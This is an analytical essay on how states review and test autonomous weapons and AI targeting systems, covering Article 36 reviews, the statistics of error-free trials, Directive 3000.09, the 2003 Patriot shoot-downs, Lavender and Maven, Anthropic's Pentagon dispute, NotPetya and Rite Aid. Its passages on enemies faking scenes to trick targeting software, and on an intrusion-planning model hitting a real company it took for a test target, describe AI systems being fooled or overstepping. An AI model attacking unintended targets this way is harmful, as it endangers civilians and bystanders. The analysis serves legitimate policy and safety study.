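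## Finding out before deployment: legal review and testing

The states in Geneva agreed that no one may use an inherently indiscriminate system, but they set up no body to decide which systems those are, so the state that wants the weapon decides. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An honest review can keep an unreliable system out of service before it harms anyone, which a court cannot do. How well this works depends on who reviews the weapon and how much tests can prove about a machine that will operate in places the testers have never seen.

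### The Article 36 review

Because the duty covers study and development, a ministry should start its review while the weapon is still a design, when changes cost little, and repeat it before fielding the finished weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad has to do its own review, since the seller may have joined fewer treaties or may expect to fight in different places. Lawyers generally treat a major modification as a new weapon.

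The reviewer is usually a military lawyer or a small committee inside the defence ministry, working from a file prepared by engineers and testers. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews lists what the file should cover, including the weapon's intended targets, the accuracy and reliability of its targeting mechanism, the area it affects, and whether its effects can be confined to the target. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewer would also need the target profile, the false positive rate in each kind of terrain and weather, and a description of what the munition does when it loses contact with its operator. A single accuracy figure is nearly useless, because the share of strikes that hit civilians depends on how many civilians are present.

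The reviewer approves a weapon if they find that none of its expected uses would be unlawful. If some would be, the reviewer usually approves it with restrictions, such as a ban on flights over towns or a rule that an operator must confirm each strike. The reviewer rejects a weapon only when no restriction would make it lawful. They can also ask for more tests or a different design. This is probably what happens to most bad weapons, since a manufacturer would much rather modify a weapon than have it formally rejected.

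Outsiders see very little of the legal review of weapons. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but published counts have generally found only about twenty states known to run reviews, including some that never joined the Protocol. Sweden and the United States began in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The United Kingdom has published a description of its procedure but does not routinely publish its reviews. The few reviews in circulation include American memoranda from 1985 and 1990 that approved a type of open-tipped rifle bullet for snipers and are mostly about the wounds it causes.

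No government appears to have published a review that rejected a weapon for being indiscriminate by nature. Reviewers may have done so privately, since Article 36 does not require a state to publish anything, and some weapons with serious faults may never reach a final decision. Reviewers therefore cannot look up how bad a weapon had to be for another country to reject it, although court records do give figures for the Orkan rocket.

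### What a clean test record proves

A developer might show a loitering munition 3,000 civilian vehicles, one after another, and find that it ignores every one. This does not prove that the false positive rate is zero. If the chance of a mistake is p for each vehicle, and one mistake does not make another more likely, the chance of getting through n vehicles without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and call that value the 95 per cent upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

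p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty trials without a mistake show only that the error rate is probably below 10 per cent. It takes 300 to lower that bound to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to support a claim of fewer than one mistake in 1,000.

A munition that makes an average of one mistake in 1,000 trials will get through 3,000 trials without one about 5 per cent of the time, so a ministry that tested twenty such munitions should expect one to pass by luck. The test will also fail some munitions that are better than the standard.

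| True false positive rate | Chance of no mistakes in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a system about thirty times better than the claim it is trying to prove. A test that allows one mistake can support the same claim, but it needs about 4,750 trials in total, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300. The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing after each mistake and stop whenever the results looked good.

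Each trial has to give the munition a real chance to make the mistake being tested for. Flying over an empty field 3,000 times does not test how it treats buses. The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 images are 100 frames from each of 30 video clips, and the software tends to get a whole clip right or wrong, the developer has closer to 30 trials, and the bound rises back to about 10 per cent.

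A pooled result can also hide poor performance in one setting. If only 100 of the 3,000 vehicles appeared at night in a village, the bound for villages at night is 3 per cent, even though the bound for all 3,000 is lower. Reviewers who take the normal-use reading need evidence for each setting in which the army expects to fight. Eight settings (day or night, dry or wet, farmland or village) would take 24,000 clean trials at 3,000 each. Reviewers could start from existing scenarios. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a field manual and a compendium of scenarios from the UN's disarmament research institute, covering air, land and sea in wars between states and in civil wars.

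Testers can do this without firing thousands of missiles. They can fly a munition without its warhead over ordinary traffic and record what it would have struck, or run the software on recorded scenes. These trials are much cheaper than live firings, so 24,000 is a large but not unreasonable number. Reviewers could also accept a weaker claim for a weapon that will meet few civilians, though the law does not specify what rate they should aim for.

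### Why old results expire

The formula works only if the trials resemble what the weapon will encounter in war. Testing a thousand more cars on the same range narrows the bound for that range but not for a city. Shaya's radar network did very well in the landscapes it was trained on and badly elsewhere, so it would have passed a long test in those landscapes.

War also changes what civilians do. Families leaving a front-line town may drive farm lorries at night without lights, in a column, with mattresses and tarpaulins tied over the load. From above, they look more like a military convoy than any civilian traffic a tester would film on a peacetime road. Such traffic is easiest to find in a war, and an army cannot test the weapon on fleeing families. It can safely introduce the weapon first where no civilians live, but there are no civilian vehicles there for it to mistake for military ones,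 so a clean record there doesn't measure its false positive rate.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the software's mistakes. If the software misreads one scene in 10,000, random testing will seldom find that scene, but an enemy who finds it can reproduce it every day. Most soldiers want to hide their own vehicles, so they exploit missed targets more often than false ones. This can still harm civilians indirectly. If the enemy disguises its tanks as lorries, the attacking army may retrain its software to catch them, and the retrained software may flag more real lorries.

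Any such update raises the question of how much of the old evidence still holds. Strictly, a new version needs its own trials, and an army that updated its munitions every month would need 36,000 trials a year without a mistake to keep claiming an error rate of one in 1,000 for a single setting. In practice developers rerun the recorded scenes from earlier tests. This helps them notice when the new version has lost an ability the old one had, but it is a poor way to estimate the error rate, particularly when developers have studied the failures in those scenes and changed the software until they disappeared, because the software may still fail in new scenes.

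The best response to these difficulties is to keep collecting evidence after the weapon enters service and to withdraw it if the evidence shows it is too unreliable. Someone has to find out what each strike hit and report mistakes to the reviewer. The rules also have to make the first approval provisional.

### The review clauses in the Geneva text

The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, which the group revised several times before adopting its final report, included a section on what states should do before deployment and throughout a system's life. Under its first clause, which repeated the substance of Article 36, states "should" conduct legal reviews to determine whether using the system would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. States could also voluntarily share their review practices, taking into account national security and commercial secrecy.

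This adds little for parties to Additional Protocol I, which already have the duty, and the draft stated that the new steps came in addition to existing legal obligations. For the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey, which have not joined the Protocol, it would be a recommendation. Turkey, whose industry makes drones capable of autonomous operation, wanted nothing stronger than a recommendation. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

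The clause on modifications went a little beyond the wording of Article 36. Under it, states should review any change that has a "significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. A sensible reading would include retraining the software on new images, even if the airframe and warhead stayed the same. But a state may not know whether a small update is significant until it has tested the system.

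Under the testing clause, states should ensure that people understand the system's capabilities and limitations "in their expected use" by evaluating it, including in realistic simulations. The words "expected use" fit the normal-use reading, since they tie testing to the places where the army expects to fight. The clause sets no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate and requires no independent tester, so a state could run fifty simulations and plausibly claim to have followed it.

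The draft was firmer about what happens after a strike. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of IHL. Those reports would be a reviewer's best source of field error rates, but the draft did not connect them to legal review. A mechanism that looks only for violations may also ignore machine errors that are not violations, which are the ones a reviewer needs to count.

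### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public rules on approving autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before the first decision and a full one before the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the system's design and intended use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets.

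Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need a legal review and ordinary testing. One kind is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose.

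The other important exemption is for weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack by firing at objects, not people, under an operator's supervision. It includes ships' guns and air-defence missiles guarding a base.

The testing rules deal with most of the problems described above. Weapons must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures. After a system passes its initial operational tests, developers must check each further change for damage to its critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. A substantial change in the algorithms, the targets, the places of use or the enemy's expected countermeasures triggers a new senior review. Requiring another review when the enemy changes tactics is a good rule, although someone has to decide that the change is substantial.

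Testers also have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data, so that they can correct a mistake soon after finding it. This requirement is also sensible, but it conflicts with the demand for evidence, because an army that can change its software overnight will be tempted to deploy it the next morning, long before anyone has run 3,000 new trials.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended strikes to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as removing all risk by never firing. One under secretary is responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions, but the department does not seem to have published any. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though the separate legal review is still required.

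The Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews, so it is hard to say how the process works in practice. In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon system's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense, a trade publication, described the 2023 rewrite as a clarification that imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

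The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial AI, but it also requires testing and orders officials to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. It distinguishes reliability, which is performing without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. Success on a test range is evidence of reliability but much weaker evidence of robustness.

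The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The stated purpose is to protect the forces from their suppliers, but the requirement would also help reviewers, who cannot vouch for software that a contractor can alter after the tests.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn that a hurried update risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He added that an adversary might fake targets to make an American weapon kill civilians or allied soldiers, so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. Most discussions of countermeasures leave out this motive. Deception meant to cause false positives therefore belongs among the expected circumstances of use that a reviewer considers, alongside the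 more familiar tricks for hiding tanks.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon apply the directive to mission planning because members worry about software that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Some decision-support systems would then fall under rules written for weapons.

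### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failures of a weapon with automated target classification happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot saw on the plane's instruments that a radar was locking on, fired at it, and hit the radar of a Patriot battery. No one was injured.

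A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad because they covered the many such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

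The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in 2005. It credited the system with eight certain successes and one probable success against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the system had millions of chances to make a mistake. The panel observed that with so many chances, even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

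Those figures give two very different error rates. The system destroyed two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. But it made only about eleven engagements that destroyed something or should have, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of them were wrong. Both rates are correct, and they differ so much because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. By the 3/n rule, showing in advance that the loss rate was below one in 20,500 sorties would have taken about 61,500 sorties without a loss, which is 50 per cent more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign and more than any peacetime exercise could have provided.

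Testers could tell that Patriot had a fault without measuring how often it occurred. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the US Army for decades, later wrote that operational tests had already shown it misclassifying what it tracked, and that neither software upgrades nor crew training had dealt with the problem properly. A single observed failure with a known cause can be more useful to a reviewer than thousands of trials without a failure, because it shows which conditions to test next.

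A reviewer should not have concluded that Patriot was indiscriminate by nature. Its main job was to hit ballistic missiles, which hardly resemble anything civilian, and it did that well. The rule also protects civilians, and the men killed were military aircrew. Still, the same software might have assessed an airliner that strayed into that airspace, so the findings are relevant to the rule even though no civilian died.

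The army should have restricted the system first and retrained crews second. It could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to match those Iraq was likely to fire, and barred crews cut off from the communications network from firing at anything in that category unless it was plainly attacking them. Retraining would have helped crews recognise a false alarm, but a person with one minute to decide and a definite label on the screen has little information to judge by. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, and noted that this would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training. Every battery ran much the same software and followed the same procedures, so the army had reason to treat the loss of the Tornado as a warning about all of them in the ten days before the second shoot-down.

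### Libya, Ukraine and Russia

Nothing published about more recent weapons is as thorough. The available figures mostly concern aim. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that software guiding Ukrainian drones through the last part of their flight raised their success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to about 70 or 80. Much of the gain comes from overcoming jamming, which cuts the link between the pilot and the drone. The pilot has already picked the target before the software takes over, so the figure measures how often the drone reaches that target and does not measure how often software would pick the wrong one.

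The same limitation applies to Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while onboard software could adjust a drone's path after it lost its signal and help identify and rank targets. A reviewer should have had little trouble approving this, because the targets were military aircraft on military airfields and the operators could see them. If the software had failed, the most likely result would have been a wasted drone or a damaged runway.

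The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is a harder case. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between the operators and the munitions. Some analysts concluded that it had selected its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator carries out its strikes. Even if the analysts are right, the report gives no count of wrong strikes, so it does not show that the drone was too unreliable to deploy. Some of the retreating fighters may also have been surrendering or wounded, which would have made them unlawful targets whatever uniform they wore. A reviewer should have approved the drone for use under an operator's control, but withheld approval from any autonomous mode against people until somebody had tested whether it could recognise a surrender.

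Reviewers also have to decide what to examine when a weapon can do more than its owner says it will. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can find and track targets by themselves, as supervised by an operator who can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each strike. If a commander can change that with a setting, the reviewer should ask for test results both with and without operator approval of each strike. An army under heavy jamming has a strong reason to switch, because a drone that waits for permission can't strike once it loses its link to the operator.

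The Russian V2U is the strongest recent candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets in a populated country. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition when Russia deployed it in February 2025. Its sensors and software reportedly let it find, choose and attack targets where radio control is impossible. No public source gives the number launched, the number of vehicles struck, or the number of those vehicles that were civilian.

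Russia is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it had a duty to review the V2U drone before using it. On the public evidence, nobody outside Russia can say whether the drone is indiscriminate by nature, but a Russian reviewer with the test file could say much more. If the file showed long runs without errors against civilian traffic near the front, in the seasons and weather the army expected, approval for that area would be defensible. If it contained nothing about villages, the reviewer should have forbidden flights over them and asked for a flight boundary that would hold under jamming. If the army could not keep the drone away from villages and could not show that it recognised a civilian van, the reviewer should have rejected the drone.

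## Whether the test fits AI systems that are not weapons

AI systems that only propose targets, write text, spread between computers or watch shoppers can err often enough to hurt people whatever their users intend, so the reasoning behind the ban on indiscriminate weapons might extend to them. Whether it does depends on what exactly a reviewer would judge, which is harder to identify for these systems than for a drone. It also depends on whether that thing has a "nature" at all or only good and bad uses.

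### Software that recommends targets

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza for air strikes. According to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. It sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. Officers typically spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

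According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army says that the software's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two accounts partly consistent. In both, the software processes the data first, but they differ on how much analysis follows. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while the army was using it.

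The 10 per cent is a share of the people Lavender marked, not the false positive rate. +972 reported that the system had marked up to 37,000 people, out of a population of about 2.3 million. If it marked 37,000 and a tenth were mistakes, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. That is about one in 600 of the people it should not have marked, which is the false positive rate.

The figure is also uncertain. It reportedly came from checking a random sample of several hundred names. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people. The checkers reportedly asked whether each person belonged to an armed group. In the ICRC's view, a member of such a group loses protection from attack only if their continuing role is to fight, so someone the checkers correctly identified as a member could still have been protected.

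Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon system. It produced a list that the army could equally have used for arrests or wiretaps. Asking whether a list is indiscriminate by nature makes little sense, because its effects depend entirely on what people do with it.

However, Article 51(4) covers methods of combat as well as weapons, and a reviewer could treat the list, the 20-second check and the bomb together as one method. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check that looks only at the target's sex catches an error only when the marked person turns out to be a woman or a girl. Such a procedure makes nearly the same errors as a machine that fires by itself, and it would be odd if the law treated the two very differently.

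Even so, the procedure probably does not meet the definition. On the reported figures, nine in ten of the people it selected were members of armed groups, so it did not strike fighters and civilians "without distinction". The army could also have repaired it by checking each name properly, which suggests that the fault lay in how the army used the list. The rules on attacks fit better. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, has time to look further, and checks only the target's sex has not done everything feasible to verify the target. But to apply these rules, an investigator would need evidence of what officers knew and did before each strike.

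The American counterpart is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts in the army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. The training images were mostly of deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere. If reliability is judged against human performance, Maven fell short. But an identification score combines missed tanks with lorries mistaken for tanks, and only the second kind of error endangers civilians.

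Newer public information is mostly about speed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven's main software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target, suggests aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and lets the user order the strike from the same screen. CSIS maintains that this speeds up decisions without loss of rigour because analysts still validate the labels, but it gives no error rate.

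Drew Cukor, who founded the programme, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the assembling, each analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets without spending less time analysing each one. But in exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, with about a hundredth of the staff. On these numbers, the remaining factor of three came from people analysing faster or from software doing some of the analysis. The comparison is crude, because the two cells may have worked differently, but a reviewer ought to ask how the extra time was saved.

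### A language model in a weapon

Maven's language functions have so far run on Claude, a general-purpose model from the American company Anthropic. According to CSIS, such models can answer analysts' questions and find patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic accepted such military work, but its terms for the Pentagon excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked the company to drop these limits and allow "all lawful uses".

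Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he had also told officials by email that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

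No law required Anthropic to make this judgement. The ban on indiscriminate weapons binds those who fight, Article 36 binds states, and Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own staff. The company applied its own test, which resembles the ban in some ways because it depends on what the machine can do, however good the commander's intentions. The test is also as vague as the ban, because Amodei's statement contains no error rate and no figure for how reliable a system must be.

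Under IHL, though, a reviewer would judge a particular munition with a particular target profile, and Claude would be one component. A language model has no normal use as a weapon, because most people use it for things like writing and programming. Using Claude to compare radar signatures on the high seas would also differ from using it to pick out fighters in a street. Anthropic's limit did not separate these cases and covered every weapon that takes people "out of the loop entirely".

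There is a reasonable explanation for such a broad limit. The District Court found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model and had no technical means of enforcing the contract. An army can confine a doubtful weapon to the open sea, but a supplier in this position cannot confirm that the army has done so, and must either trust the customer or refuse the whole class.

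The Pentagon answered that the limits were unnecessary because legislation and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This is partly right, since a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature can never be used lawfully and a contract for "all lawful uses" therefore excludes it. But on the Pentagon's own definition, the contract would cover even a very unreliable munition if it could be used lawfully somewhere, such as in a desert. Anthropic's limit therefore mattered most for weapons that pass if one lawful use is enough but fail if the test is their normal use. The two sides also disagreed about who should judge the weapon. The Pentagon's clause left that to its own lawyers and testers, whereas Anthropic's limit applied a judgment the supplier had already made.

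The dispute then moved away from reliability. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the District Court in California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the narrower statute was unlawful. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

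On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the broader statute to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny the government its function. It found that Anthropic met this definition because it shapes each new version of Claude through training. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant the statute to reach deception and sabotage. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

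Both courts were deciding questions of procurement law and constitutional rights, so neither had to rule on whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

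Whatever the court does, a supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a legal ban. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. The refusal keeps one model out of autonomous weapons, but another supplier's model may be no more reliable. It also does not change Claude's role in recommending targets.

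### Software that attacks computers

Malicious software fits the ban better, because code does much the same thing wherever it runs. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, includes a rule against cyber weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The rule repeats both parts of the test for weapons, which cover aim and effects. The project's director, Michael Schmitt, also defended autonomous weapons with the example of the empty desert.

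NotPetya is the obvious candidate for software that is indiscriminate by nature. On 27 June 2017 it entered computers through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread through connected networks using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. Within hours it had disabled computers at companies far outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at more than 10 billion dollars.

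NotPetya did not have a narrow target profile. It destroyed data on whatever vulnerable machines it reached, and its makers could not recall it. But malware can spread widely and still have a narrow target profile. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant before researchers discovered it in 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers but was written to sabotage only equipment that matched a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. It was like an autonomous weapon that searches a wide area but attacks only targets that match its profile. The Tallinn experts thought that malware of this kind would not violate the clause on effects.

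Even for NotPetya, the result depends on which of the two readings of "by nature" applies. Someone could in theory release it inside a military network with no outside connections, the digital equivalent of using a weapon in an empty desert. It would therefore pass the test on the any-lawful-use reading, but it fails on the normal-use reading because its makers planted it in software that ordinary businesses used to file their taxes.

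The test is also hard to apply because the ban concerns attacks, and wiping a computer may not count as damage. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted that loss of function can count as damage if someone has to replace physical parts. Some would also include cases where the owner has to reinstall the operating system. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days, so it suffered an attack on the broader view but perhaps not on the narrower one. A missile that put a port out of action for ten days would clearly be an attack.

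AI also makes the test fit worse. An engineer can analyze a worm's code and work out what it will do to any machine it reaches, but a model that plans its own intrusion may do something different each time. If such a model mistakes a real company for a test target, its tools may work precisely but on the wrong target. The question is then again whether the user can predict and confine errors in target selection.

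### Rite Aid's cameras

The closest civilian equivalent of a ban on an unreliable recognition system came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In its complaint of 19 December 2023, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, after which employees followed, searched or expelled customers, or called the police. In one case, the system matched a Black woman with a picture that employees described as a white woman with blonde hair.

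The agency did not calculate an error rate, and probably could not have, because Rite Aid mostly had not recorded whether its alerts were right. The agency relied instead on matches that could not be true. More than 2,000 alerts matched the same person in distant places within a short time. One picture in the database set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops in five days. The shops shared this fault, and an average error rate over all the pictures would have hidden it.

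The errors were also unevenly distributed. About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. Shops in these other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system (0.6/0.2 against 0.4/0.8). Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, but employees generally did not see the scores. Like the officers who approved Lavender's names, these employees were the human check on the system but had little information on which to overrule it.

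Under the settlement that the FTC announced, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must also stop using any similar biometric system if it "cannot control potential risks to consumers". This wording is close to the clause in Article 51(4) on effects that users cannot limit. But the ban applies only to Rite Aid. Another company could install the same software, because the FTC's case was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures, such as asking the supplier whether anyone had tested the product. The supplier's contract expressly disclaimed the software's accuracy. Nobody decided that the software could not be fixed, and no court tested the allegations at trial. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before the five years were up.

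### Defective designs

Product liability law judges the product itself. An injured person can sue over a design without proving that the maker meant harm, and a successful claim means that every copy has the defect. In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), an influential summary of the law, generally requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In Martić, by contrast, the appeal judges held that it was irrelevant whether the Krajina army had a better rocket.

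The commentary to the Restatement mentions that some courts have suggested an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs, which are so dangerous and of so little use that the maker is liable even if no better design was possible. Its example is an exploding cigar that sets a man's beard on fire. This exception is the closest civilian law comes to "indiscriminate by nature", since neither instructions to the user nor a comparison with other cigars would spare the maker liability. But the exception depends on the product being nearly useless, whereas a weapon that cannot be aimed is unlawful however useful its owner finds it. A court would therefore rarely call an AI system manifestly unreasonable if it helped many people and badly harmed a few.

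The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use is close to the normal-use reading, because neither an improbable safe setting nor a bizarre misuse determines whether the product is defective. The directive is weak as a test of reliability because it works through compensation, so a company can go on selling a system that injures people if the profits exceed the claims.

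### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the one major law that both bans some AI systems outright and regulates accuracy, and it mostly treats the two separately. Its bans, in force since 2 February 2025, depend largely on a system's purpose. For example, the Act forbids certain kinds of social scoring and the building of facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, even if the system is perfectly accurate.

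The EU AI Act separately requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people at a distance, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. The Act sets no figure, but the provider must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for systems like these until December 2027 at the latest.

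One ban does rest partly on unreliability. The Act forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer people's emotions, and the reasons in its preamble include that such systems have limited reliability and fail to generalise across cultures and situations. Lawmakers concluded that the technology makes too many errors to be used in these places, and they banned it there so that nobody has to measure each product. But they exempted medical and safety uses, where the same software might be just as unreliable, so the ban also depends on the power that employers and teachers hold over the people whose faces they scan.

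For remote identification of the kind Rite Aid used, the Act will generally require two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The law will therefore require more checking before a guard in Lyon stops a shopper than any specific rule requires before an officer approves a name on a list like Lavender's.

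### How the rules compare

| What is judged | Threshold | Circumstances that count | Does intent matter? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | "Cannot be directed" or limited; no figure | Disputed: any lawful use, or normal use | No | The state that owns it; courts afterwards |
| An attack based on recommended targets | Everything feasible to verify the target | That attack | The attacker's knowledge does | The same |
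| Claude in autonomous weapons | "Not reliable enough"; no figure | All fully autonomous weapons | No | The supplier, by contract |
| Malware used in war | As for weapons, if the harm counts as damage | Disputed, as for weapons | No | In practice, prosecutors using computer crime law |
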